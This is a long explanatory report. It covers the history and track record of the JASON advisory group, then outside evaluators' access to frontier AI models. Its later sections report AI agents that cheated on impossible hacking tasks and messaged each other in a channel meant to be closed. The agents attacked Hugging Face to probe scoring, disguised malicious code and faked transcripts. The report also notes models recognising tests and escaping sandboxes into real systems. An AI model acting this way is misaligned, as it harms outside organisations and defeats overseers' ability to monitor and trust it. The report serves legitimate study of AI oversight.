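JASON's supporters in Congress also did more in 2019 than in 2002. Holt's letter may have put some pressure on the Pentagon in 2002, but Finkbeiner credits defense officials with the rescue. In 2019, Cooper made the problem public, and NNSA announced its contract 16 days later. Congress then gave JASON a legal claim on the Pentagon's attention, which Hemley and his colleagues could not have won alone. Lawmakers had a practical reason to help because they were using JASON to check Pentagon and NNSA programs.

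The Jasons' willingness to lose a contract kept DARPA from choosing their colleagues, but it did not fund the next summer's work. If the research office had refused to help, JASON would probably have closed. The members could take that risk because most had permanent university jobs and spent only part of the year on JASON. That willingness was of little use in 2019, because the Pentagon had made no demand that they could refuse.

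### The contract in 2026

The 2021 contract allowed up to $46.98 million in orders over five years, or about $9.4 million a year, compared with roughly $3.5 million in 2002 and $7 million in 2019. Inflation accounts for part of the increase. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by Defense Daily, named the acquisition office as the customer, as Congress had intended. MITRE was the only bidder, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, a page compiled from federal contracting records.

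By early 2026, the contract had room for only about $1.7 million more in orders. In March, the Pentagon ordered another year of management from MITRE for up to $7.0 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026). That brought total orders to $52.3 million, so the Pentagon had to raise the contract's limit. It posted a notice of the increase on March 10, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026). The Pentagon also moved the deadline for placing new orders from March 31 to August 27.

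On May 21, the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage JASON after that, with responses due by June 4. It planned to consider only federally funded or university-affiliated centers, citing the need for unbiased research. MITRE, JASON's current manager, and IDA, its first, could still compete because both run federally funded centers.

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new contract by early October 2026. Unless it has quietly extended the August deadline, agencies may have no way to order new studies through MITRE. JASON may still be working, since orders placed before the deadline can continue. The management order from March runs until February 28, 2027, so MITRE can presumably keep the offices open until then.

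The delay may be routine. The Pentagon also took longer than planned to replace the contract in 2020, and its search in May suggests it intended to keep JASON. If it has changed its mind, the 180-day rule should give Congress time to object, if the rule is still in force. But the rule applies when the Pentagon "terminates" the arrangement, and the law does not specify whether letting a contract expire counts. In 2019, the Pentagon maintained that it did not count.

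## How good has JASON's advice been?

Anyone deciding whether to keep paying for JASON would want to know whether its findings were right and whether they changed what the government did. Correct findings don't always change policy, as JASON learned from its 1966 study of the bombing of North Vietnam, and a government can also follow advice that is wrong.

It is hard to find out how good JASON's advice has been or how much influence it has had. Most of the group's reports disappear into classified programs or get lost in the government's decision-making, according to Finkbeiner, and JASON doesn't track what becomes of them. Sponsors told her that Jasons were often arrogant and naive but also smart and reliably objective, but would discuss the group's influence only in generalities. Most accounts of JASON's successes therefore come from its members.

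The savings members claim are especially hard to check, because when an agency cancels a weapon on JASON's advice, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. The Army's rail gun is a partial exception, since the Navy never put its own version into service.

Outsiders can compare a few JASON studies with later events. The four below are unusual because they are public or well documented. JASON has probably written several hundred reports since 1960, so four cases aren't enough to judge its advice overall.

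### Carbon dioxide and the climate

In the summer of 1978, JASON studied how burning coal, oil and gas would affect the climate. In *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*, MacDonald, Abarbanel and nine colleagues (1979) told the Energy Department how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and when that might happen. They thanked outside scientists who, they admitted, knew far more about the field than they did.

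Carbon dioxide warms the ground by absorbing infrared radiation that would otherwise escape into space. In the simplest calculation, the air absorbed all infrared wavelengths equally, and doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the surface by 2.8°C. A version that divided the infrared into nine bands gave 3.8°C. Henry Abarbanel then built a model in which heat flows from the equator toward the poles, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. It gave an average warming of 2.4°C, with 0.7°C at the equator and 10 to 12°C at the poles. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledged that the model handled clouds poorly and ignored differences between the northern and southern hemispheres.

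These estimates have held up well. A few months later, a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney put the warming near 3°C, give or take 1.5. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4. Abarbanel's figure is just below that range, and the two simpler calculations are inside it. The Arctic has warmed three to four times as fast as the planet, as JASON expected of the polar regions. Antarctica has warmed much less, a difference JASON's model could not have shown because it treated both hemispheres alike.

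MacDonald and colleagues suggested that such crude models might work because the average temperature depends mostly on the balance between incoming sunlight and outgoing heat, and less on the details of winds and currents. Their evidence was that very different models gave similar answers.

The date was much less accurate. JASON expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2035 if the use of fossil fuels kept growing by 4.3 percent a year, as it had for three decades. People were releasing about 5.54 billion tons of carbon a year in 1978. If that amount grows at a continuous rate *g*, the total they release in *t* years is

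total = (5.54 / *g*) × (*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

The air already held about 702 billion tons of carbon, and JASON assumed that half of what people released would stay there, so people would have to release about 1,404 billion tons to double the amount in the air. With emissions growing 4.3 percent a year (a continuous rate of *g* = 0.042), that would take 58 years, until 2036.

In fact, annual emissions from fossil fuels roughly doubled between 1978 and 2024, growing about 1.5 percent a year. With *g* = 0.015, the same formula gives 105 years, or 2083. JASON's carbon accounting was reasonable, but its forecast of fuel use was far too high. It warned that 4.3 percent was probably an upper limit and gave later dates, up to 2060, for slower growth, but all of those scenarios had fuel use growing by at least 3 percent a year until 2000.

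The actual concentration of carbon dioxide was about 425 parts per million in 2024. JASON measured doubling from the level at the time, 332, so the doubled level would be 664. If the concentration rose by 3 parts per million a year, it would reach that level after 2100. Scientists now usually measure from the pre-industrial level of about 280, which would put doubling around 2070 at the same rate.

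The next year, *The Long Term Impacts of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Levels* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1980) repeated JASON's forecast of 2035, assuming growth continued at 4.3 percent.

The 1979 study had some influence, mainly on research. Together with Charney's report, it helped persuade Congress to order a larger Academy study in 1980. William Nierenberg, one of the JASON study's 11 authors, led the Academy study, and historians still argue about whether he played down the danger. Gordon MacDonald spent decades calling for action on climate change, but Nierenberg, William Happer and Steven Koonin, who all chaired JASON, later cast doubt on climate science or on policies to limit fossil fuels. Happer had helped write the 1980 report.

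### An artificial star

Adaptive optics, the once-secret technique that Claire Max wanted released, works by measuring the distortion in a bright star's light and bending a flexible mirror hundreds of times a second to cancel it. The star has to appear very close to the object being observed, and most of the sky has no suitable star. The Pentagon wanted sharp pictures of satellites and a way to aim laser beams through the atmosphere, so it needed a reference light it could put anywhere in the sky.

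An engineer had already suggested shining a laser into the lower atmosphere and using the light that air molecules scatter back. During JASON's 1982 summer study, Happer proposed aiming higher, at a thin layer of sodium atoms that meteors leave about 90 kilometers up. A yellow laser tuned to exactly the right wavelength makes these atoms glow. Happer was an atomic physicist who had spent years studying how such atoms respond to light.

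The height matters because light from a nearby source spreads out in a cone and misses some of the air that starlight passes through. For a telescope of diameter *D* and an artificial star at height *H*, the cone's width at height *h* is

width = *D* × (1 − *h* / *H*)

If the turbulence is 10 kilometers up and the telescope is 10 meters wide, an artificial star at 15 kilometers samples a circle of turbulence only 3.3 meters across, while one at 90 kilometers samples a circle 8.9 meters across, nearly the telescope's full width.

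Happer was right. Military researchers tested a sodium guide star in the 1980s, and after the government released the work in 1991, astronomers built their own. Some of the largest telescopes in Hawaii and Chile now use sodium lasers. Astronomers have used them to follow stars orbiting the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, work that contributed to the 2020 Nobel Prize in physics. Of the four cases, this is the clearest one in which JASON was right and its sponsor acted on its advice.

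Dyson's estimate that secrecy delayed astronomers by ten years may be too high. Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, published the idea of a laser guide star in 1985 without knowing about the secret work. After that, the secrecy mainly hid the test results, which were valuable because they would have shown observatories that an expensive and unfamiliar system worked.

### Crickets in Havana

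From late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Cuba reported headaches, dizziness and hearing problems, often after hearing a strange, piercing sound, which some of them recorded. Officials suspected an attack with sound waves or microwaves, and the illness became known as Havana syndrome. In 2018 the State Department asked JASON what could explain the sounds and the injuries.

JASON analyzed eight recordings and concluded that the most likely source was the Indies short-tailed cricket. It thought microwaves were very unlikely. Pulsed microwaves can make a person hear clicks by slightly heating tissue inside the head, but a telephone's microphone would not pick up that sound. JASON knew of no single source of energy that could have produced both the recordings and the reported injuries. It could not say what had made people ill, though it suggested that psychological effects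 might have played a part.

An independent study supports the cricket finding. In January 2019, while JASON's work was still secret, the biologists Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Zapata compared a recording published by the press with the calls of various insects. They identified the same cricket as JASON and showed that echoes inside a room could explain the small differences between its call and the recording.

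The cause of the illness is much less certain. In 2020 a National Academies committee judged that pulsed radio-frequency energy, which includes microwaves, was the most plausible explanation it had examined for the most distinctive early cases. JASON studied the illness again in 2021, when people in many other countries had reported symptoms, and again found no convincing evidence of an attack with a weapon using such energy. In 2023 most American intelligence agencies judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible. In 2024 government doctors reported no significant differences between brain scans of patients and those of healthy people in similar jobs.

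Opinion then shifted slightly the other way. In January 2025, two of the seven intelligence agencies involved put the chance that a foreign power had at least developed such a weapon at roughly even. A year later, news organizations reported that American agents had bought a device undercover that emitted pulsed radio waves, and that the Pentagon had been testing it. Some investigators suspected it was linked to the illnesses, but others doubted it. Even if the device works, that wouldn't show that it was used on diplomats. JASON's finding about the crickets could also be right even if its finding about the weapon is wrong.

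The 2018 study seems to have had little effect. The State Department kept it secret until 2021, while officials and journalists continued to discuss the sounds as possible evidence of an attack. Releasing the analysis earlier would at least have let biologists and acoustics experts test it.

### General AI, as seen from 2016

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON about the sudden progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The office particularly wanted to know whether the field was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. It thought the military needed such machines and wanted to develop the science behind them.

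Before writing *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON heard from 17 people over three days in June and July. Two were officials from the sponsoring office, and only one of the 17, Peter Norvig of Google, worked for a company. This was a narrow selection, because companies were already responsible for some of the biggest advances. The report itself noted that leading research increasingly required computing power and data that only large organizations had.

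Most of the progress came from deep learning, in which a computer adjusts millions of numbers in a layered network until it gives the right answers to a large set of examples. JASON called deep learning's effects revolutionary but expected it to affect AGI "only modestly". When the sponsor asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for general intelligence, JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." It advised the Pentagon to spend modestly on AGI and concentrate on AI that helps people do their jobs.

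JASON's assessment of deep learning was fair for 2016 but a poor guide to the next ten years. JASON expected the technology to contribute little to general abilities, but by 2026 developers had used it to build single AI models that could write software, discuss a photograph and solve difficult mathematical problems. People still disagree about whether any of these models amounts to artificial general intelligence, partly because they define it differently, but deep learning has produced most of the progress toward general abilities.

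JASON had described much of what drove this progress. It explained that networks became more accurate when researchers increased the network's size, the training data and the computing power together. It estimated that training a network could easily take between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By outside estimates, developers have since used more than 10²⁵ for a single model, at least ten thousand times the top of JASON's range. In June 2017, five months after JASON's report, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Nobody could have expected JASON to predict that design, but it could have asked what might happen if computing power kept growing.

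In one passage, JASON came close to predicting today's AI models. It showed a street scene with an accordion player and noted that no computer could discuss whether a passerby would put money in his tip bag. It added that deep learning might one day do this, given a large enough record of human activity. Today's models, trained on enormous collections of text and images made by people, can discuss such a picture.

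JASON's warnings about reliability have held up better. It described an experiment in which a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looked like random noise, the picture still looked like a panda to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON argued that nobody could know how a network with millions of adjustable numbers would respond to every input, which made it hard to verify that a weapon using one was safe. Networks have become far more capable since then, but developers still can't guarantee how one will behave in every situation.

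JASON contradicted itself on self-driving cars. In the summary of its report, it called them "limited less by technology than by policy", but in a later chapter it said that after millions of hours on the road they were only becoming acceptable in easy conditions, and listed problems such as snow, roadworks and careless children. The chapter was more accurate. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but companies spent years working on the unusual situations it described and still limit where the cars can go.

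News coverage made JASON sound more certain than it was. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, presented JASON's opinion as a prediction. JASON had written that most computer scientists considered talk of such a threat "at best uninformed", and it clearly agreed. The Federation of American Scientists added that sentient machines might always remain fiction, which JASON had not said.

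It is hard to tell what the Pentagon did with JASON's advice on AI. It opened a joint AI center in 2018, consistent with JASON's call for more investment, but many others were recommending the same thing.

### Where JASON went wrong

In both failed forecasts, JASON understood the technical process but misjudged how much fuel or computing people would put into it. In 1979 it assumed that fuel use would keep growing rapidly, but growth slowed. In 2017 it did not consider how far growth in computing might go, and companies spent enormous sums on it. These were opposite mistakes, so neither more extrapolation nor less would have fixed both. Physicists can calculate how much heat carbon dioxide traps, but they can't derive the price of oil or the ambitions of technology companies from first principles.

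JASON's findings were better on narrower questions, where it could, for example, compare a recording with a cricket's call or calculate how light returns from a layer of sodium. The 1967 study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam also relied on calculations that readers could follow, though nobody ever tested its conclusions in war.

Critics of JASON might also suspect that its members, brilliant in one field, can be overconfident in another. The climate study shows signs of this. MacDonald and colleagues joked that, as physicists, they had welcomed the chance to show that biology was irrelevant to carbon dioxide, until three biologists convinced them it was critical. If they had not invited the biologists, they might have left out how forests and soils store and release carbon.

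The study also contains a reply to this criticism. The Jasons wrote that they had listened to specialists, who made them aware of the problems with existing climate models, and had then tried to work out what they could from basic principles. Members also usually argue that isolated government scientists need outsiders to check them. Happer's artificial star supports their case, since he used his knowledge of atoms to solve a problem in optics.

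Ignorance of the field doesn't fully explain the AI study either. JASON relied on a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no sign that machines with their own long-term goals were likely soon. It also heard from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, so the Jasons knew about the disagreement when they sided with the majority. Newcomers can learn the majority view in a few days of briefings, but they need longer to judge when it might be wrong.

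### How to test the advice fairly

A proper test of JASON's advice would start with a list of all its studies, including the secret ones. Reviewers with clearances could then assess a random sample, so that famous successes and embarrassing failures didn't count too heavily. The Pentagon could compile at least part of the list, since the 2019 law requires it to report on recent studies before dropping JASON.

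JASON would also have to state its predictions in a form that someone could check. In 1979 it warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet could lose a third to a half of its volume in 100 years, but it gave no probability and said the timing was unknown. Reviewers could not fairly call that right or wrong. If JASON attached a probability *p* to each prediction, they could score it as

score = (*p* − *x*)²

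where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An adviser who gave a 10 percent chance to something that then happened would score 0.81, and one who gave it 60 percent would score 0.16. A single score means little, but an average over many predictions would show whether JASON did better than the sponsor's own staff or another advisory board answering the same questions.

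Some predictions depend on a condition. If JASON says that carbon dioxide will double by 2035 provided fuel use grows by 4.3 percent a year, reviewers should judge the calculation separately from the assumption about growth. When a sponsor cancels a project, reviewers may never learn whether it would have worked, though another country's attempt might provide some evidence.

To measure JASON's influence, reviewers would need to know what each sponsor planned to do before it asked for advice, what it did afterward, and why. Without knowing the original plan, they might credit JASON with a decision the sponsor had already made. Agencies may not want to record this information, because the record would also show when they ignored good advice.

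## What access do outside researchers get to advanced AI systems?

Outsiders who want to know whether an AI model is safe face the same difficulty as outsiders judging JASON, because the organization under review holds most of the evidence. The few companies that develop the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decide how much to show the outside evaluators who test their models. Until recently, evaluators often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. In 2026 a few evaluators began working inside the companies, though the two sides are still arguing about the terms.

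### What each kind of access shows

Anyone with an account can question a model and record its answers. Computer scientists call this black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least this level of access because it produces evidence about the actual system. A tester can repeat a question thousands of times, invent new ones, and see what other users would see.

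The tester learns much less about rare failures. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions. A model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of that result, which is still 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. So a model that fails three times in a thousand could pass, and if customers asked it ten million questions a day, it would give about 30,000 dangerous answers a day. Good testers look for weak points instead of asking at random, but some models can recognize a test and behave better than usual.

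Researchers who test a model this way can also lose their accounts. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, they have to ask it for that help, which usually breaks the terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith or close their accounts. It objected to letting a company decide alone what counted as good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then did. These promises would protect researchers who have no agreement with a developer, but would not give them access to anything new.

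The next level is access to a model without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and run separate programs, called classifiers, that block such requests. When a model refuses, a customer can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. With the safeguards removed, a tester can find out which is true, and can see what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The tester still has to examine the public version to find out how well the safeguards work.

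Evaluators with deeper access can study the model's internals, including its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this lets auditors mount stronger attacks, trace how a model reaches an answer, and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see training data, code and the developer's own test results. An auditor with the training data can check whether it included the test questions, or whether training rewarded the model for cheating.

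Some risks depend on how the developer uses a model internally. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, points out that a model could cause serious harm inside the company long before its release, and that the danger depends partly on whether the company monitors the model and responds to warnings. Evaluators need internal records and conversations with staff to judge this. When METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks, it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

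An evaluator with a desk inside the company can also follow up on things he didn't know to ask for. A written request for documents works only if he knows what the company has, but a colleague in the next office may mention a monitoring system that failed last week. But an evaluator who spends months among people he likes may find it harder to criticize them.

Even complete access would not make the tests reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it is very hard to learn much from a test about situations it doesn't cover. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thought the results were becoming less accurate as AI systems grew more complex.

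Through private agreements, developers have given a few evaluation organizations much of the access that Casper and colleagues asked for in 2024. Most researchers still have little more access than a customer does.

### Who tests the models, and who pays?

The British government tests AI systems through its AI Security Institute. The United States does so through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In their first joint test, in 2024, the two institutes examined an Anthropic model before its release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The model completed 90 percent of the cybersecurity tasks meant for non-experts and 36 percent of those meant for apprentices. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented.

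The American institute did this work under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so they don't need developers' money, but voluntary agreements still leave them dependent on developers' goodwill. The public knows little about how long the institutes get with each model, or whether a developer can ask for changes to the institutes' reports.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risks, that it had also used METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a commercial security firm. OpenAI gave them early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release.

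METR has the most detailed public record of such access. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, which are models that work through tasks by themselves using software tools. A METR employee and a Redwood employee carried out a second three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. METR accepts free use of developers' models, but its policy is not to take payment from a developer for an independent assessment. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments from the previous six months.

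For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. A company could therefore keep non-public facts out of the public report, but it didn't write METR's conclusions.

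Redwood and Apollo are much smaller groups that have relied largely on philanthropic grants. Apollo also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. Like METR, both need developers' cooperation to study unreleased models.

Commercial testers usually work for the developer. In *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Reuters reports seeing a contract that bars such a firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly put such terms in their contracts, but an AI developer's trade secrets may include the facts that show whether a model is dangerous. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the problem was partly money because nobody had settled who would pay evaluators.

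Developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. If the second rule covered whole organizations, METR could not carry out its current plan to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers have some reason to worry, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

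### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest public example of outsiders investigating such an incident.

OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

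The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But their recorded reasoning indicates that they expected a second check on how they had obtained the flags. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never set up such a check.

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigate seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such incidents, and OpenAI added one about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The investigators expected to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all.

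On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI, the company under investigation, had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a much more complete set, which brought the total to about 1,300. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have seen less than a quarter of these transcripts.

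To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, however. The check would probably catch a careless omission, but not a deliberate one that removed the same agents from both sets.

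They could not read all this themselves. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours between them. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. Even if each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours, and reading 1,300 would take 65,000 hours.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI supplied its GPT-5.6 Sol model free, and they used about $400,000 worth. At first the model's cybersecurity classifiers interfered with the work, so OpenAI turned them off. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed the investigators 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to read the 1,300 imagined transcripts in a little over three minutes.

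### What METR could not check

About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had been running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR was using the model to investigate the model's own misconduct. METR admitted it could not rule out that the model had lied. METR didn't catch it lying, but found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

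The other 95 percent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so METR could not query it or test how it would behave under different conditions. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data, although they interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth.

Some transcripts were also unreliable because the agents had developed ways to fake parts of them. METR found fakes in about 7 percent of the set. All the fakes it found looked like small tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to notice, so the true figure could be higher.

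The agreement left out several questions that the public might consider more important. METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had spread, how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's repairs would prevent another attack. Agents had been using similar message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigation covered neither. According to The Decoder, METR had said a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months.

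OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public one to 30. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model had been trained and used. METR could say whether important material was missing, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

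The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that, while drafting, their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of their judgment calls. Few evaluators would admit this, and the admission makes the report more credible. Their worry also means that OpenAI could influence the report without asking for anything, since METR needed OpenAI to give it access again.

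Anthropic had a similar problem that summer. In cybersecurity tests, its Claude models had got out of environments that were supposed to be sealed off and into the systems of real organizations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In July 2026 Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders. This was sensible, because more tests would set the models hacking again and could hurt someone else, but it also kept outsiders from checking the models' hacking abilities when there was most reason to. Reading the records of past tests carries no such danger, so a developer that stops live tests can still let outsiders investigate. METR has since begun investigating Anthropic's incidents.

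### The September pledges

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to put independent evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On September 29, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord does not specify how the reviews should work.

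The terms under negotiation were less generous than those described in the speeches. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter asking for broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

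One person told Reuters that three days later Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legal advice or the design of the models.

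Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval. Only METR has the third level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

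In September, Anthropic announced its first choice as an embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture is far too large to need Anthropic's fees, but the joint business still gives it a reason to want Anthropic to do well. The open letter asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

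A METR study of Anthropic published on November 5 shows how secret evidence can limit the value of publication rights. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The work had begun before the embedding agreement, and Anthropic had provided test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details would have shown rivals how to speed up. That may be true, but readers mostly have to take METR's finding about the speed on trust.

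### OpenAI's first evaluators

OpenAI took longer. In October it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out, and dismissals like these may make employees more cautious.

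On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit, will look for gaps in the company's own tests of whether its models do as people intend, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, looks more like a contractor than an auditor because it will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

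The terms of Apollo Research's access to OpenAI are the best documented. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team can question checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, so it may be able to see when such behavior first appears, while a test of the finished model could show only that the behavior was present.

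OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR had proposed in October that evaluators be able to interview staff privately. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This warns readers, but an employee who knows of a problem nobody wrote down may still be unable to get it into the report.

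| Evaluator and developer | People and time | The developer's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face attack | Three people for six days | Could remove any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Six people | Can require narrow redactions but can't block publication; METR may criticize the redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Can refuse permission to publish |
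| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Can withhold confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo may explain the effect |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. He has a good case, since employees don't normally need the company's permission to talk to most of their colleagues. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and as support for its promises under the White House accord, which called for less than Altman had offered. Apollo called the pilot a first step toward broader rights.

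### What the law requires

All these arrangements are voluntary, and the developer chooses the evaluator. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts would answer to the Commission, so a developer could not replace them.

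The Commission can order an evaluation when a developer's documents leave it unclear whether the developer is obeying the law, or when the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk that could affect the whole EU. It does not have to inspect every model. An embedded evaluator might notice a problem months before anything prompted an official inquiry.

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Regular audits happen whether or not a regulator suspects a problem, but their value will depend on who picks the auditors and what the auditors can see. California's approach includes a register of AI auditors, which can help the public find out who is doing this work but doesn't give those auditors access to developers.

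A California law in force since January 2026 also bars developers from punishing safety staff for reporting serious dangers from AI to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The law does not extend the same protection to employees who go to a private evaluator such as METR or Apollo.

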